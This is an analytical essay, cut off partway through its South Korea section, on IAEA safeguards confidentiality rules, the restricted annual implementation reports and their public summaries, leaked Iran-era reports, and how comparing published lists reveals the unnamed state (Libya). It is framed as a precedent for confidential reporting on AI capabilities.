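# IAEA confidential safeguards reports, their public summaries and the leaked Iran reports: what they imply for reporting on AI capabilities

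## Who receives IAEA safeguards findings, and under what rules

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, has since 1957 promoted the civilian use of nuclear energy and checked that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. It calls its inspections and accounting "safeguards". Governments receive the detailed findings in restricted reports, while the public receives only a short summary. For more than twenty years, journalists have also obtained the restricted reports on Iran before their official release. This two-tier system is a working precedent for confidential reports to governments on what AI systems can do.

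Most safeguards today rest on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force in 1970. A state that joins the treaty without nuclear weapons must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement covering all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Negotiators work from a model text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually cited as INFCIRC/153. Iran's agreement, in force since 15 May 1974, follows the model almost word for word. The IAEA published it as *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974), or INFCIRC/214.

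### What safeguards check

The IAEA's model text gives the objective of safeguards as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", and deterrence through the risk of early detection. The state divides its nuclear plants into accounting zones, called material balance areas, and records what each zone receives, produces, ships and loses. Inspectors take their own measurements and compare them with the state's records. Seals and cameras help show whether anyone moved material between visits. Safeguards findings start from the technical conclusion for each zone, which is the amount of material unaccounted for over a set period, with limits of accuracy.

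The discovery of Iraq's weapons programme in 1991 showed that bookkeeping cannot expose a plant the state never declared. From 1992, the IAEA's governing board insisted that safeguards test whether a state's declarations are complete as well as correct. Inspectors now also use environmental samples, satellite images, trade data and tips from other governments. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*, write that information from states has been very important in most, if not all, non-compliance cases, but that the IAEA should treat it as questionable until independently confirmed. The IAEA's files therefore hold other governments' intelligence as well as the inspected state's own data, and each supplier has its own reasons for wanting secrecy.

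### From an inspector's notes to the Board

The Secretariat, the IAEA's staff under its Director General, carries out the inspections and writes the reports. The Board of Governors (the Board), which has 35 member countries, receives them. Under the IAEA's founding treaty, the Statute, the General Conference of all member states elects 22 of these countries, and the outgoing Board designates the rest, mainly for their advanced nuclear technology. The IAEA also inspects many of the countries on the Board. The Board appoints the Director General, with the General Conference's approval, and he works under its control.

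An inspector's measurements go first to a team within the Secretariat that evaluates the state concerned. Carlson and colleagues count more than 100 of these teams. The Secretariat must evaluate each state with a comprehensive agreement at least once a year, because it must reach an annual conclusion about that state for the Safeguards Implementation Report, which goes only to member states. In the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997), the Director General described a further review in which a committee of division directors examined the evaluations and recommended follow-up to the head of the safeguards department.

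The same document shows how closely the Secretariat guarded data from environmental sampling, which was then new. By the end of June 1997 inspectors had taken baseline samples at eight enrichment facilities in five states, and at 39 hot cells (shielded rooms for handling radioactive material) in 26 states. Under internal guidelines, the samples stayed anonymous throughout the analysis. The Secretariat then prepared an evaluation report on each facility for discussion with the state. The inspected state could thus see and contest the results when other governments did not have them.

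Suspected violations take a faster route. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board finds that non-compliance has occurred, it calls on the state to remedy it at once and must inform all member states, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The Board may also make these reports without proof of a violation. Article 19 of Iran's agreement allows this if the Board finds that the Agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", but the Board must first give Iran every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

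States also have some control over what enters this process. Article 8 of the IAEA's agreement with Iran limits the Agency to the minimum information it needs. Iran may keep especially sensitive design documents on its own premises, provided that inspectors can examine them there. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) offers American companies a similar arrangement. Under its *Communication of information to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, a company can ask the NRC not to send a sensitive document to the IAEA in Vienna, but must identify the document and give full reasons. If the NRC agrees, it chooses a place where the IAEA can read the document.

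### Article 5, clause by clause

The oldest secrecy rule, Article VII.F of the IAEA Statute, bars the Director General and staff from disclosing industrial secrets or other confidential information that they learn through their work. The duty is "subject to their responsibilities to the Agency", so they can still report to their superiors and to the Board. The staff regulations extend the duty to the period after employment ends.

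Paragraph 5 of the model agreement adds a promise to each inspected state. In Iran's agreement it appears as Article 5, in three parts.

Article 5(a) requires the Agency to "take every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets and other confidential information. It imposes a duty of care but sets no standard for which precautions are sufficient.

Article 5(b)(i) goes much further, providing that the Agency "shall not publish or communicate to any State, organization or person any information" that it obtains in implementing the agreement. The ban covers harmless facts, such as the quantity of fuel in a research reactor's store, as well as secrets, such as the design of an enrichment plant.

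All safeguards reporting depends on an exception in the same sentence. The Agency may give specific information to the Board, and to staff who need it for their safeguards duties, "but only to the extent necessary" for the Agency to meet its responsibilities under the agreement. The text does not specify who decides what is necessary. The Secretariat decides first, because it drafts the reports. Under the IAEA's text, a state that objects can ask the Board to consider a question of interpretation, and can take an unresolved dispute to a three-member arbitral tribunal whose decisions bind both sides. The tribunal cannot rule on the Board's findings under Article 19.

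The exception mentions the Board, which has 35 member governments, but not the other member states. In practice, the IAEA sends Board documents to every member state, the United Nations and certain other intergovernmental bodies, according to *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say*, an April 2015 investigation by McIntosh and Burr for the National Security Archive, a research organisation in Washington.

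Article 5(b)(ii) allows publication of "summarized information on nuclear material" only if the Board decides to publish it and "the States directly concerned agree thereto". Article 5 does not define a summary, but a more detailed side agreement with Iran apparently does. Iran's ambassador quoted that agreement in a letter that appears in the IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). Under the passages he quoted, the Agency may publish the amounts and types of nuclear material, in a standard accounting unit, and a list of the facilities that contain it. Iran concludes that no report on its programme may be made public without its consent.

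Article 5(b)(i) protects information that the Agency obtains, but it is less clear whether this includes the Agency's own conclusion about a state. If it does not, the IAEA could publish its conclusion without the state's agreement, as long as it withheld the underlying data. If conclusions are protected too, even a one-line public finding would need a legal basis elsewhere.

### The 1997 protection regime

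After Iraq, the IAEA wanted more information and wider access, and states wanted firmer promises of secrecy in exchange. In June 1996 the Board set up a committee to draft a supplementary agreement, the Model Additional Protocol. Its chairman recorded that the Board wanted strict confidentiality rules to cover both the new information and the whole verification process. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) treats the protection of safeguards information as one of a dozen major issues in the talks.

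The outcome was Article 15 of the protocol, which requires the Agency to maintain "a stringent regime to ensure effective protection against disclosure" of secrets and other confidential information. The regime must include general principles and measures for handling such information, conditions of employment for staff, and procedures for breaches or alleged breaches. The breach procedures add to Article 5, which requires the Agency to take precautions but provides no procedure if they fail.

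Two Board papers set out the confidentiality regime. The Secretariat submitted the first, GOV/2897, in March 1997. The Board "generally endorsed" it, the IAEA reported that September, but members suggested ways to strengthen it and widely supported consulting an open-ended group of experts. The group met on 6 November 1997, and the Board later adopted the supplementary paper, GOV/2959. The Board had already approved the protocol on 15 May 1997, although on Iran's account the committee drafted the protocol on the assumption that the Board would adopt a confidentiality regime before it or together with it. At the May session, the Board also asked the Director General to review the regime periodically and report on how it was working.

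Iran's letter, reproduced in an IAEA circular, is a complaint against the Agency and quotes only some points from the two papers. According to one of those points, a state may ask the Secretariat to classify a particular document as "safeguards confidential", and the Secretariat cannot declassify it without that state's consent.

The Statute binds the Director General and his staff, while Article 5 and Article 15 bind the Agency. None of the three requires a government that receives a Board document to keep it secret. Iran argues that such a duty follows from membership, and has asked the Director General to remind members of it. An IAEA official told McIntosh and Burr that the Agency is "of course not in control of how the recipients treat the documents".

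### Markings and levels of access

The first page of an IAEA document often shows who may see it. Iran's safeguards agreement is marked "GENERAL Distr.", for general distribution, and anyone may read it. Board papers are marked "RESTRICTED Distr." and "For official use only", and their document numbers begin with GOV. Some older papers were marked "PARTICIPANTS only", which meant that even some IAEA members could not see them.

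The "restricted distribution" marking gives less protection than its name suggests. In 1996 the Secretariat told the Board that the two labels on Board papers had "never been defined and are subject to differing interpretation". It added that governments handled the papers under their own national rules, doubtless with varying strictness. Iran has asked the Agency to mark every report on its programme "confidential", arguing that "restricted distribution" protects too little. Member states read these reports on a website called GovAtom, which by Iran's count in 2021 had more than 1,000 users.

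In practice there are four levels of access.

| Level | Typical contents | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection data | Measurements, sample results, camera records, plant designs, tips from governments | Secretariat staff who need it for their duties |
| Restricted Board documents | The implementation report, the Director General's reports on Iran, other Board papers | Member states, the UN and some other intergovernmental bodies |
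| Derestricted documents | The same papers, after an official decision to release them | Anyone, though sometimes only on request |
| Texts for the public | Press releases, the Director General's public statements, the yearly Safeguards Statement | Anyone |

The last two levels are both open to everyone, but a derestricted report keeps the detail the IAEA wrote for diplomats, while a public statement contains only what the IAEA chose to tell the public. A leak has the same practical effect as derestriction, but without an official decision to release the report.

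Even at the second level, member governments receive the Secretariat's conclusions without being able to retrace all the steps that led to them. Carlson and colleagues, who have a century of combined experience inside and outside the IAEA, complain that there is too little transparency to judge whether the Secretariat's quality controls work as described. The old system prescribed the same frequency and intensity of inspection for every plant of a given type, so outsiders could check whether it was applied evenly. The present system tailors inspections to each state, and Carlson and colleagues think something useful was lost with the old criteria.

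### The 1996 decision to release Board documents

On 15 February 1996, four months before the Board set up the committee on the protocol, the Secretariat proposed loosening the rules on the Board's papers. It cited the undefined markings, uneven handling by governments and a trend towards openness across the United Nations. McIntosh and Burr later obtained the eight-page document it sent the Board, "Proposal for the Derestriction of Board Documents", from a source outside the Agency.

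It proposed to release documents of the Board and its committees two years after the year of issue. A paper from any month of 1994 would become public on 1 January 1997, so the actual wait would run from two years to almost three. Everything from 1993 or earlier would be open at once. But the exceptions were large:

- the annual implementation report;
- documents on the Board's deliberations in closed session;
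- documents whose distribution faced a legal impediment;
- any other documents that the Board specified.

Article 5 looks like such a legal impediment for a paper full of inspection details. The Board could later release an excepted document if it decided that the grounds for restriction no longer applied. The Secretariat excepted only one document by name, the implementation report, which gives the most complete yearly account of safeguards findings.

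The Board adopted a policy in 1996. An IAEA official told McIntosh and Burr that under this policy "most" Board documents should be derestricted after two years and could then be available on request. The final terms may differ from the proposal, but as of April 2015 outsiders could not check because the Board had never published its decision. It is unclear whether the IAEA has released the text since.

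McIntosh and Burr found that by the same date the policy had led the Board to release very few documents in 19 years, with the reports on Iran as an exception. People with experience at the Agency attributed this to a cautious Secretariat, too few staff, worry that outsiders would misread technical material, and the right of states to ask for confidentiality. The IAEA had no comprehensive disclosure policy and no formal system for requesting records. Researchers could visit its archive on only five consecutive days a month. McIntosh and Burr began asking in late November 2014 whether a disclosure policy existed. They got no reply until late March, when they learned that an official had passed their question to a committee.

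Their essay argues for openness, quotes mostly critics, and overstates the case when it says that no minutes of Board meetings are publicly available. The IAEA's report to the General Conference in September 1997, a document for general distribution, lists the official record of the Board's session of 15 May 1997 among its annexes. It also reprints a Board paper from October 1996, still marked "RESTRICTED Distr." That paper became public after eleven months, well before any two-year rule would have applied. The Agency can evidently release restricted papers quickly when it wants to show what it has done.

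Some IAEA records can be found in governments' archives. McIntosh and Burr found the record of a 1958 Board meeting in the British National Archives and one from June 1969 in the US National Archives, while the Agency kept its own copies closed in Vienna. They also found a US embassy telegram of December 1976 that reproduces the text of an IAEA inspection report on Taiwan, where safeguards ran under a three-way agreement with the United States. According to the report, surveillance cameras at a research reactor failed, the Agency replaced them with closed-circuit television, and inspectors made extensive radiation measurements of the spent fuel to check the operators' account of how it had been used. In 2015 the safeguards department's historical records were still closed to researchers.

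## The annual implementation report and the public statement drawn from it

The Safeguards Implementation Report is the Secretariat's yearly account of what its inspectors did and what it concluded about each country. The 1996 release proposal named it as an exception. After presenting the report to the Board, the IAEA publishes only the opening part, which includes the Safeguards Statement. For some years, leaks have put much of the rest online, so anyone can compare the restricted and public versions.

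### The first two reports, 1977 and 1978

In the second half of the 1970s the Board asked the Secretariat to standardise how it carried out safeguards. Carlson and colleagues recount that a panel of outside experts, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, advised on a yearly report to inform the Board about inspections and the problems inspectors met. The Secretariat issued the first one, the Special Safeguards Implementation Report, in 1977, and it covered 1976.

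American officials thought the implementation report useful enough to base a policy on. In January 1978, US agencies drafted a plan to correct the weaknesses the Secretariat had admitted. Two directors at the NRC, Shea and Smith (1978), submitted the draft to their commissioners in March in *Draft Action Plan to Strengthen IAEA Safeguards*. The plan called for the United States to press for a regular report with as much technical detail as possible on the nature of each deficiency and whether anyone had corrected it. The same item ends with the instruction "avoid identification of states".

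The Director General would report findings about individual countries separately from the annual report. He would write to each country with its own inspection results and any faults, and the country would reply with the steps it was taking. If a state refused to cooperate on something serious, he would take the case to the Board. The agencies wanted to improve safeguards "without undermining the confidence of states" in the existing system or provoking arguments about national sovereignty.

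The second report came in two parts. The Secretariat sent the Board the first part, its main conclusions, on 16 May 1978, while still preparing the statistics. The same two NRC directors analysed this part that July in *IAEA Safeguards Implementation Report (SIR) Covering 1977* (Smith and Shea, 1978). The Secretariat had concluded that no diversion occurred in any of the 40 states where it inspected regularly. It considered its checks adequate to confirm the quantities of nuclear material in 34 of them, but its judgement on the other six rested partly on qualitative considerations. Those six included most of the states with bulk-handling plants, where material moves as powder, liquid or gas and inspectors have to measure it because they cannot count it.

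Smith and Shea could not check these conclusions. The Secretariat gave no criteria for "adequate" verification and did not explain what it meant by quantities "confirmed to the satisfaction of the Secretariat". In one table it rated verification adequate in two states with bulk-handling plants, but elsewhere it wrote that verification in all such states "had not yet reached the high verification standards set as a target". The NRC could not confirm that inspectors had visited every state subject to inspection.

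They were most troubled by an omission about material accounting, the basic measure of international safeguards. In the first report, the Secretariat had disclosed that most states with bulk-handling plants calculated some quantities by subtraction, which made it difficult or impossible to draw valid conclusions from their books about diversion. In the second, it mentioned measurement problems only indirectly.

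The NRC did learn how common some weaknesses were. Twenty-three states had no arrangements to report to the Agency accurately and on time, 14 lacked adequate records at their plants, and 13 lacked adequate procedures for taking a physical inventory. The Secretariat had written to 16 states about such faults, and Smith and Shea did not understand why it had written to so few.

They could also recover some of the names. The Secretariat had sorted countries into groups without naming them. The US Mission to the IAEA worked out which countries were in each group, even though the United States' own draft plan called for keeping them anonymous. NRC staff had already decoded the first report in the same way. But the Mission's key did not show which countries had significant problems, which was what a government most needed to know before exporting nuclear fuel or equipment.

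Smith and Shea found the first part "less specific and forthcoming" than its predecessor, and warned that the whole report would be of limited use if the statistics also became less specific. They gave no reason for the change. NRC staff had meanwhile suggested that future American export agreements could oblige a country to share information about its inspection problems if the IAEA reported serious deficiencies there to the Board. Under such agreements, only governments with enough bargaining power could get details that the annual report left out.

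### How the statement reaches the public

The Safeguards Statement began as a passage inside the restricted report. According to Carlson and colleagues, the Secretariat was using it by 1991 to present its conclusion for each state as a whole. The date of its first public release is unclear, but the IAEA's website has a statement for 2003.

Two leaked IAEA reports, *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019) and *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), show how the release works. On the cover of each, the Secretariat invites the Board to take note of the report and to authorise the release of its first two sections. Section A is the Statement, and section B gives the background to it and a summary. In the report for 2019, these two sections fill the first 21 of more than 90 pages.

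The Board's decision meets only one of the two conditions in Article 5(b)(ii). The other is the agreement of the states concerned, which the covers do not mention, although section B names nearly every country under safeguards. The IAEA may treat a state's silence as consent. It may also consider that Article 5 does not cover its conclusions or totals that combine many countries.

The report for 2019 is dated 29 April 2020. On 6 May, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA said that it highlighted Tehran's cooperation, according to Davenport (2020), *IAEA Nuclear Oversight Grew in 2019*, an article for the Arms Control Association. Although Iran has complained about lax secrecy, its ambassador publicly described a restricted report that was favourable to it. On 12 May a legal blogger, DJ (2020), wrote in *2019 IAEA Safeguards Implementation Report* that "a friend acting in the interest of transparency"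 had supplied a copy. Davenport also worked from a copy. The IAEA published the Statement only after reporting its conclusions to the Board in June.

Governments can also publish safeguards results from their own territory. Japan's nuclear regulator presented the results of safeguards activities in Japan at a meeting on 28 May 2020 and put them on its website (Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center, 2020, *On the Publication of the "Safeguards Statement for 2019" by the IAEA*).

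The IAEA still uses this format. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* describes the "Safeguards Statement and Background for 2024", which covered 190 states and more than 3,000 field verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear plants and other locations.

### The report for 2019 in its two versions

The IAEA published sections A and B for 2019 as a single document. The table compares it with the sections that stayed restricted.

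| Subject | Public statement for 2019 | Restricted sections only |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusions | Every state by name, in groups | Explanations of particular cases |
| States discussed individually | Iran, North Korea, Syria | Also Japan, Libya, Ukraine |
| Inspections | Totals for all states | Figures for each state (432 inspections in Iran) |
| Nuclear material | Totals for all states | Amounts in each state |
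| Costs | €142.9 million from the regular budget and €20.2 million from other contributions | Estimates for each state (€20.4 million for Iran) |
| Implementation problems | General description, with a few counts | Number of states with each problem, mostly without names |

The figures for individual states matter because they show how heavily safeguards work was concentrated on Iran, which the public totals alone do not. Davenport reports 2,179 inspections worldwide in 2019, so Iran accounted for about a fifth of them. Inspectors also made 33 of their 149 short-notice visits there.

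The public conclusions use the same standard wording for states in very different situations. For Syria, Barbados and Belize alike, the Secretariat concluded that "declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". In section B, however, it also repeated its assessment that a destroyed building at Dair Alzour in Syria was very likely a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. The two findings are compatible because the conclusion covers only declared material, but someone who read only section A would miss the more serious finding.

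Iran received the same conclusion as Mexico and the United Arab Emirates. Section B adds only a short paragraph on Iran, saying that the Agency continued to monitor the 2015 nuclear deal and listing the ten reports it had sent the Board on the subject that year. According to Davenport, the restricted sections also gave no details of the Agency's outstanding requests for access to undeclared sites in Iran, although a separate IAEA report had covered the matter in February 2020. Even a government with the full implementation report needed the Iran reports to follow the dispute over access.

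The public part covers North Korea, where inspectors had not worked since April 2009, in much more detail. For 2018, the Secretariat traced the operation of a reactor at Yongbyon almost month by month. It also described a group of buildings near Pyongyang and said the size of the main one was "not inconsistent with a centrifuge enrichment facility", a plant that can produce bomb-grade uranium. This account came from satellite images and open sources rather than inspections, so Article 5 may restrict its release less. As a result, the public can learn more about nuclear sites in North Korea, which expelled the inspectors, than about those in a country that admits them.

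The two versions differ most on obstacles to inspection. In section B, the Secretariat named four areas of difficulty: the information states provide, access for inspectors, the technical quality of national accounting systems, and states' cooperation and logistical support. It gave few numbers. Section D of the restricted report contains these findings for 2019:

- Three states kept inspectors out of certain areas inside declared plants. One of them resolved the issue during the year.
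- Five other states did not provide timely access for inspectors, or the equipment or services they needed.
- About a tenth of states caused visa problems, and about a fifth restricted or delayed the approval of individual inspectors.
- In 20 states with at least one plant under safeguards, the national authority had limited ability to check what operators told it.
- Measurements in 21 accounting zones showed bias, poor quality or poor bookkeeping.

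In the first and most important finding, the Secretariat wrote that the restrictions "precluded the Agency from verifying that there was no undeclared nuclear material" at those plants. It nonetheless concluded that none of the year's problems gave rise to a proliferation concern. This may have been a sound judgement, since national authorities had told the Agency that the closed areas held no nuclear material, and the Secretariat reported significant progress on the two unresolved cases. But member governments could not check that judgement. The NRC had the same difficulty in 1978, when the Secretariat reported serious shortfalls alongside a favourable conclusion without explaining how it weighed one against the other.

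Section D does not identify the states that restricted access. An appendix gives data on each country's submission of accounting reports and declarations, so a diplomat could probably work out which governments reported late. The states that refused access are harder to identify, although refusing access is more serious than reporting late.

### Finding the unnamed state

On the cover of the 2019 report, the Secretariat disclosed that one state had lost its "broader conclusion", but did not name the state. The broader conclusion is the strongest the IAEA draws, and it means that all nuclear material in a state remained in peaceful activities. To reach it, the Secretariat must find no sign that the state diverted declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities. Only states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol are eligible. A state that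 has received the conclusion may have fewer inspections at its declared plants. Former diplomats in Vienna had thought the IAEA was unlikely to withdraw a broader conclusion once it had granted one.

The Secretariat did not ask the Board to release the cover. But anyone can compare the section B lists for 2018 and 2019, which group states as follows.

| Group | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, with the broader conclusion | 70 | 69 |
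| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, without the broader conclusion | 59 | 62 |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 45 | 44 |
| Treaty members without a comprehensive agreement in force | 11 | 10 |
| India, Israel and Pakistan | 3 | 3 |
| The five nuclear-weapon states | 5 | 5 |

Totals alone do not show how many states joined or dropped out. A fall from 70 to 69 could mean that one state dropped out, or that two dropped out and one joined. Press coverage often gives only the totals. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*, for example, gave 70 states with the stronger conclusion and 104 with the weaker one.

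All 69 states on the 2019 list were also on the 2018 list, and only Libya dropped off. Movements between the groups confirm this. Benin, Ethiopia and Libya joined the second group. Benin had no safeguards agreement in force in 2018, and Ethiopia had no additional protocol. Both brought protocols into force in September 2019, which made them eligible for assessment, but they had not yet received the broader conclusion. Libya moved down from the first group.

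The comparison takes a few minutes and needs no restricted information. Davenport reached the same result, and someone had typed "LIBYA" beside the anonymous sentence on the leaked copy's cover. The lists of states under "integrated safeguards", the lighter inspection scheme that follows a broader conclusion, show why names matter more than numbers here. The IAEA counted 67 such states in both years because Liechtenstein joined in the year that Libya left.

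The lists identify Libya but don't explain its demotion. The explanation is in a footnote on page 25, in section C. The IAEA had been unable to verify Libya's statements about the "actual status" of previously declared nuclear material at one location, and the problem had lasted long enough to weaken the Agency's ability to apply safeguards there. Davenport thinks Libya's unstable security situation was probably the cause. If so, the demotion reflects the inspectors' access more than Libya's intentions, though a reader with only the public lists could easily suspect something worse.

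Another footnote in section C concerns Ukraine. In 2019 inspectors did not carry out one planned check at a research reactor and a related installation in Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, where Ukraine had declared nuclear material. Ukraine kept its broader conclusion. Libya's problem was a continuing failure to verify particular material, whereas Ukraine's footnote records one missed activity. The Secretariat did not explain which failures lead it to withhold the broader conclusion. Governments could at least compare the two decisions and ask about them. The public could see that Libya had dropped off the list but had no reason to look at Ukraine.

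Comparing the two lists identifies an unnamed state only if its published status changes. It cannot identify the three states that restricted access, because neither list reflects the restrictions. It would also have failed if the IAEA had published group totals without names, as the Secretariat did even for the Board in 1978. The same report names Libya in several places, so leaving its name off the cover did not hide its identity and may have been a diplomatic courtesy.

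### What happened to the inspection results

The full report used to contain a direct measure of the inspectors' performance. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, compared the reports for 2000, 2010 and 2015 in a briefing to nuclear materials specialists. He found that the Secretariat had gradually removed this measure while adding financial information (Heinonen 2017, *A return to transparent safeguards reporting*).

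In 2000 the Secretariat judged each plant against two goals. The quantity goal covered the checks inspectors needed to conclude that nobody had diverted a "significant quantity" of material over the accounting period, usually a year. A significant quantity is roughly enough for one bomb, for example 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. The timeliness goal covered the interim checks that would reveal a sudden diversion. These were due more often for material that a state could use in a weapon sooner: once a month for separated plutonium, every three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and once a year for low-enriched uranium.

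Inspectors could meet each goal fully, partly or not at all. They partly met the quantity goal if they completed the checks on the most likely diversion routes. They partly met the timeliness goal if they did the required work in more than 70 per cent of the relevant periods and did not overrun certain deadlines by more than 30 per cent.

The report for 2000 emphasized direct-use material, which can go into a weapon without further enrichment or conversion in a reactor. Inspectors fully met the quantity goal at 88 per cent of the 276 plants with such material and partly met it at 7 per cent. They fully met the timeliness goal at 85 per cent. Of the 58 plants where direct-use material had not been through a reactor, and was therefore easier to handle, inspectors fully met the quantity goal at 93 per cent and partly met it at 2 per cent. They missed it altogether at about three of these plants,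 which held some of the most dangerous material under safeguards.

Heinonen stresses that a missed goal is not evidence of diversion. A broken camera or an uncooperative operator can cause one. In 2000 the Secretariat analysed each failure and its causes without disclosing the plant or the country.

By 2010 the Secretariat reported only whether inspectors had met their "objectives" at each type of plant. It no longer separated quantity from timeliness, singled out direct-use material or analysed the reasons for failure. By 2015 it reported no results. The table compares the figures. Those for 2010 are totals from Heinonen's separate tables for four groups of states.

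| Type of plant | 2000: quantity goal fully met | 2010: objectives met | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | 158 of 182 | 178 of 194 | Not reported |
| Reprocessing | 3 of 4 | 7 of 8 | Not reported |
| Enrichment | 6 of 9 | 11 of 14 | Not reported |
| Conversion and fuel fabrication | 34 of 38 | 41 of 52 | Not reported |
| Other | 109 of 119 | 218 of 235 | Not reported |

The two columns of results use different measures, so they do not show whether inspections improved. Heinonen's numbers for power reactors with full, partial and no attainment in 2000 add up to 184, two more than the total he gives. Neither problem affects his main point about the information that disappeared.

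The 2015 report still recorded how much inspection work the IAEA did. In states with a comprehensive agreement but no additional protocol, inspections at enrichment plants rose from 73 in 2010 to 249 in 2015, and the days inspectors spent there rose from 433 to 1,707. Governments could see that the IAEA was working much harder at these plants, but they could no longer tell whether the extra work was enough.

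Heinonen attributes some of the change to new methods. A worldwide count of goals met made sense under the old uniform criteria, which the Secretariat had given to member states in 1990 so that they could assess its credibility. Once the Secretariat tailored its objectives to each state, the count meant less. A plant's score also matters less when the conclusion about the country draws on much besides inspections.

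This explains why the old tables had to change, but it does not justify publishing nothing in their place. According to Heinonen, the Secretariat's internal guidelines still required inspectors to meet minimum goals for quantity and timeliness at each plant and in each state. The Secretariat presumably still had the results, but governments stopped receiving them. It was also slow to produce a substitute. Its report for 2019 described work on new performance targets for judging the effectiveness of safeguards across a whole state. It had tried the targets internally for seven states and was still analysing the results at the end of the year.

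Heinonen knows the system from the inside, but he is a former official who preferred the earlier practice. He accepts that the changes could be seen as a natural step towards more meaningful reporting. Governments can learn more about states' conduct from the 2019 report's counts of access problems and faulty measurements than from a table of goals met, but in 2000 they had better evidence for judging the Agency's own performance.

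### The argument over publishing the full report

The argument for releasing more to the public is that citizens of the IAEA's member states pay for inspections and rely on the results, but don't get the evidence they need to judge the conclusions. Even governments struggle to connect the reported problems with the conclusions, so a wider group of independent readers might press the Secretariat to explain its reasoning. Heinonen argues more narrowly that the Secretariat should restore the link between inspection results and conclusions while still protecting confidential information. The report for 2000 suggests that this is possible.

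In *IAEA Safeguards*, a 2019 study for Sweden's nuclear regulator, Rockwood, Mayhew and colleagues also favour more openness, but of a different kind. They recommend short public briefs on issues important to the IAEA, training in the history of safeguards for new diplomats, and better communication with member states. They think the Agency's messages to states that have not accepted an additional protocol should focus less on "identifying bad actors" and more on the benefits of safeguards. Publishing a list of every government that obstructed an inspector would be hard to reconcile with that advice.

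Rockwood and colleagues describe a dispute inside the IAEA that also shows the limits of disclosure. When the Secretariat developed its method of evaluating each state as a whole, some governments questioned how it obtained and assessed information. From 2013 the Director General gave the Board three reports on the method, and the Secretariat held several technical briefings open to all member states. Some governments still objected. Rockwood and colleagues distinguish states that are sincerely unaware of the Agency's legal authority from states that are "wilfully unaware". More information can help the first group, but it will not persuade governments whose objections are political.

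The American draft plan of 1978 already contained two lasting objections to publication. Publicity about weak inspections could reduce confidence in the whole system, and naming individual states could turn technical faults into disputes about sovereignty. The second objection matters in practice because inspectors depend on the inspected government for visas, access and customs clearance. A government that expects public embarrassment may cooperate less or take longer to admit a mistake. Article 5 is also a legal obstacle to publishing the tables on individual states, which show how much nuclear material each one holds.

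Another risk is misreading. For example, Davenport's generally careful article reports that the IAEA oversaw over 8 per cent more nuclear material in 2019 than in the previous year. The Agency's figure for 2018 was 212,814 significant quantities, and Davenport herself gives its 2019 figure as about 216,400, an increase of less than 2 per cent. The error did no obvious harm, and publication would allow more people to catch such errors. Still, a similar mistake about missing plutonium could cause alarm before anyone corrected it.

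The strongest candidate for release is the middle of the report, where the Secretariat counts implementation problems, mostly without naming anyone. Keeping it restricted is hard to reconcile with what the public part contains. In section B for 2019, the IAEA named 32 states that still had an outdated version of a protocol for countries with little or no nuclear material, but it did not tell the public that three unnamed states had kept inspectors out of parts of their plants. Having an outdated protocol can embarrass a government but is little indication of danger, while denying inspectors access directly affects how reliable the Agency's conclusions are.

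Readers may try to identify the states behind an anonymous count. If the statement mentions "three states" out of 183, suspicion would probably fall first on the states that are usually suspected, whether or not they were responsible. The Secretariat could reduce this risk by publishing ranges or delaying the figures' release. The old tables of inspection goals are less risky, provided that the Secretariat merges categories with very few plants. The table for 2000 included only four reprocessing plants, so readers could easily have traced a single failure to a short list of countries.

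## South Korea and Egypt, 2004 to 2009: which report carried the findings

The IAEA's Director General can send the Board a special report on a single country instead of holding a serious finding for the annual report. Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, did so for South Korea in November 2004 and for Egypt in February 2005. Scientists in both countries had worked with nuclear material for years without the required declarations to the IAEA. The Board made the South Korea report public after 15 days. It did not ask for the Egypt report to be released, and when more undeclared material came to light there, ElBaradei did not send a second report. In a two-tier system, the choice of which findings get their own report therefore comes before any decision about what to publish.

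### What South Korea had not declared

ElBaradei's special report, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), covers four kinds of undeclared work.

| Activity | When | Material | How the IAEA learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical enrichment | 1979–1981 | 700 g of natural uranium powder, barely enriched | Asked about it after finding open sources |
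| Plutonium separation | 1982 | 2.5 kg of irradiated uranium containing about 0.7 g of plutonium | Particles in samples from 1997 |
| Uranium metal production | 1980s | About 154 kg | Inspections after August 2004 |
| Laser enrichment | 2000 | 200 mg of enriched uranium, 10% uranium-235 on average and up to 77% | South Korea's declaration of 23 August 2004 |

Uranium enriched to 77 per cent could in theory be used in a weapon, but the amounts were tiny. The irradiated fuel contained less than a ten-thousandth of the plutonium that the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb. South Korea estimated that less than 40 milligrams of this plutonium ended up in the solution its scientists obtained.

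South Korea said it had discovered the laser experiments in June 2004, and volunteered them in its first declaration under its additional protocol. But inspectors had been asking to see the laboratory since December 2002, and South Korea had refused twice. In March 2004 it let them in but did not let them take samples, and still maintained that the laser programme used no nuclear material.

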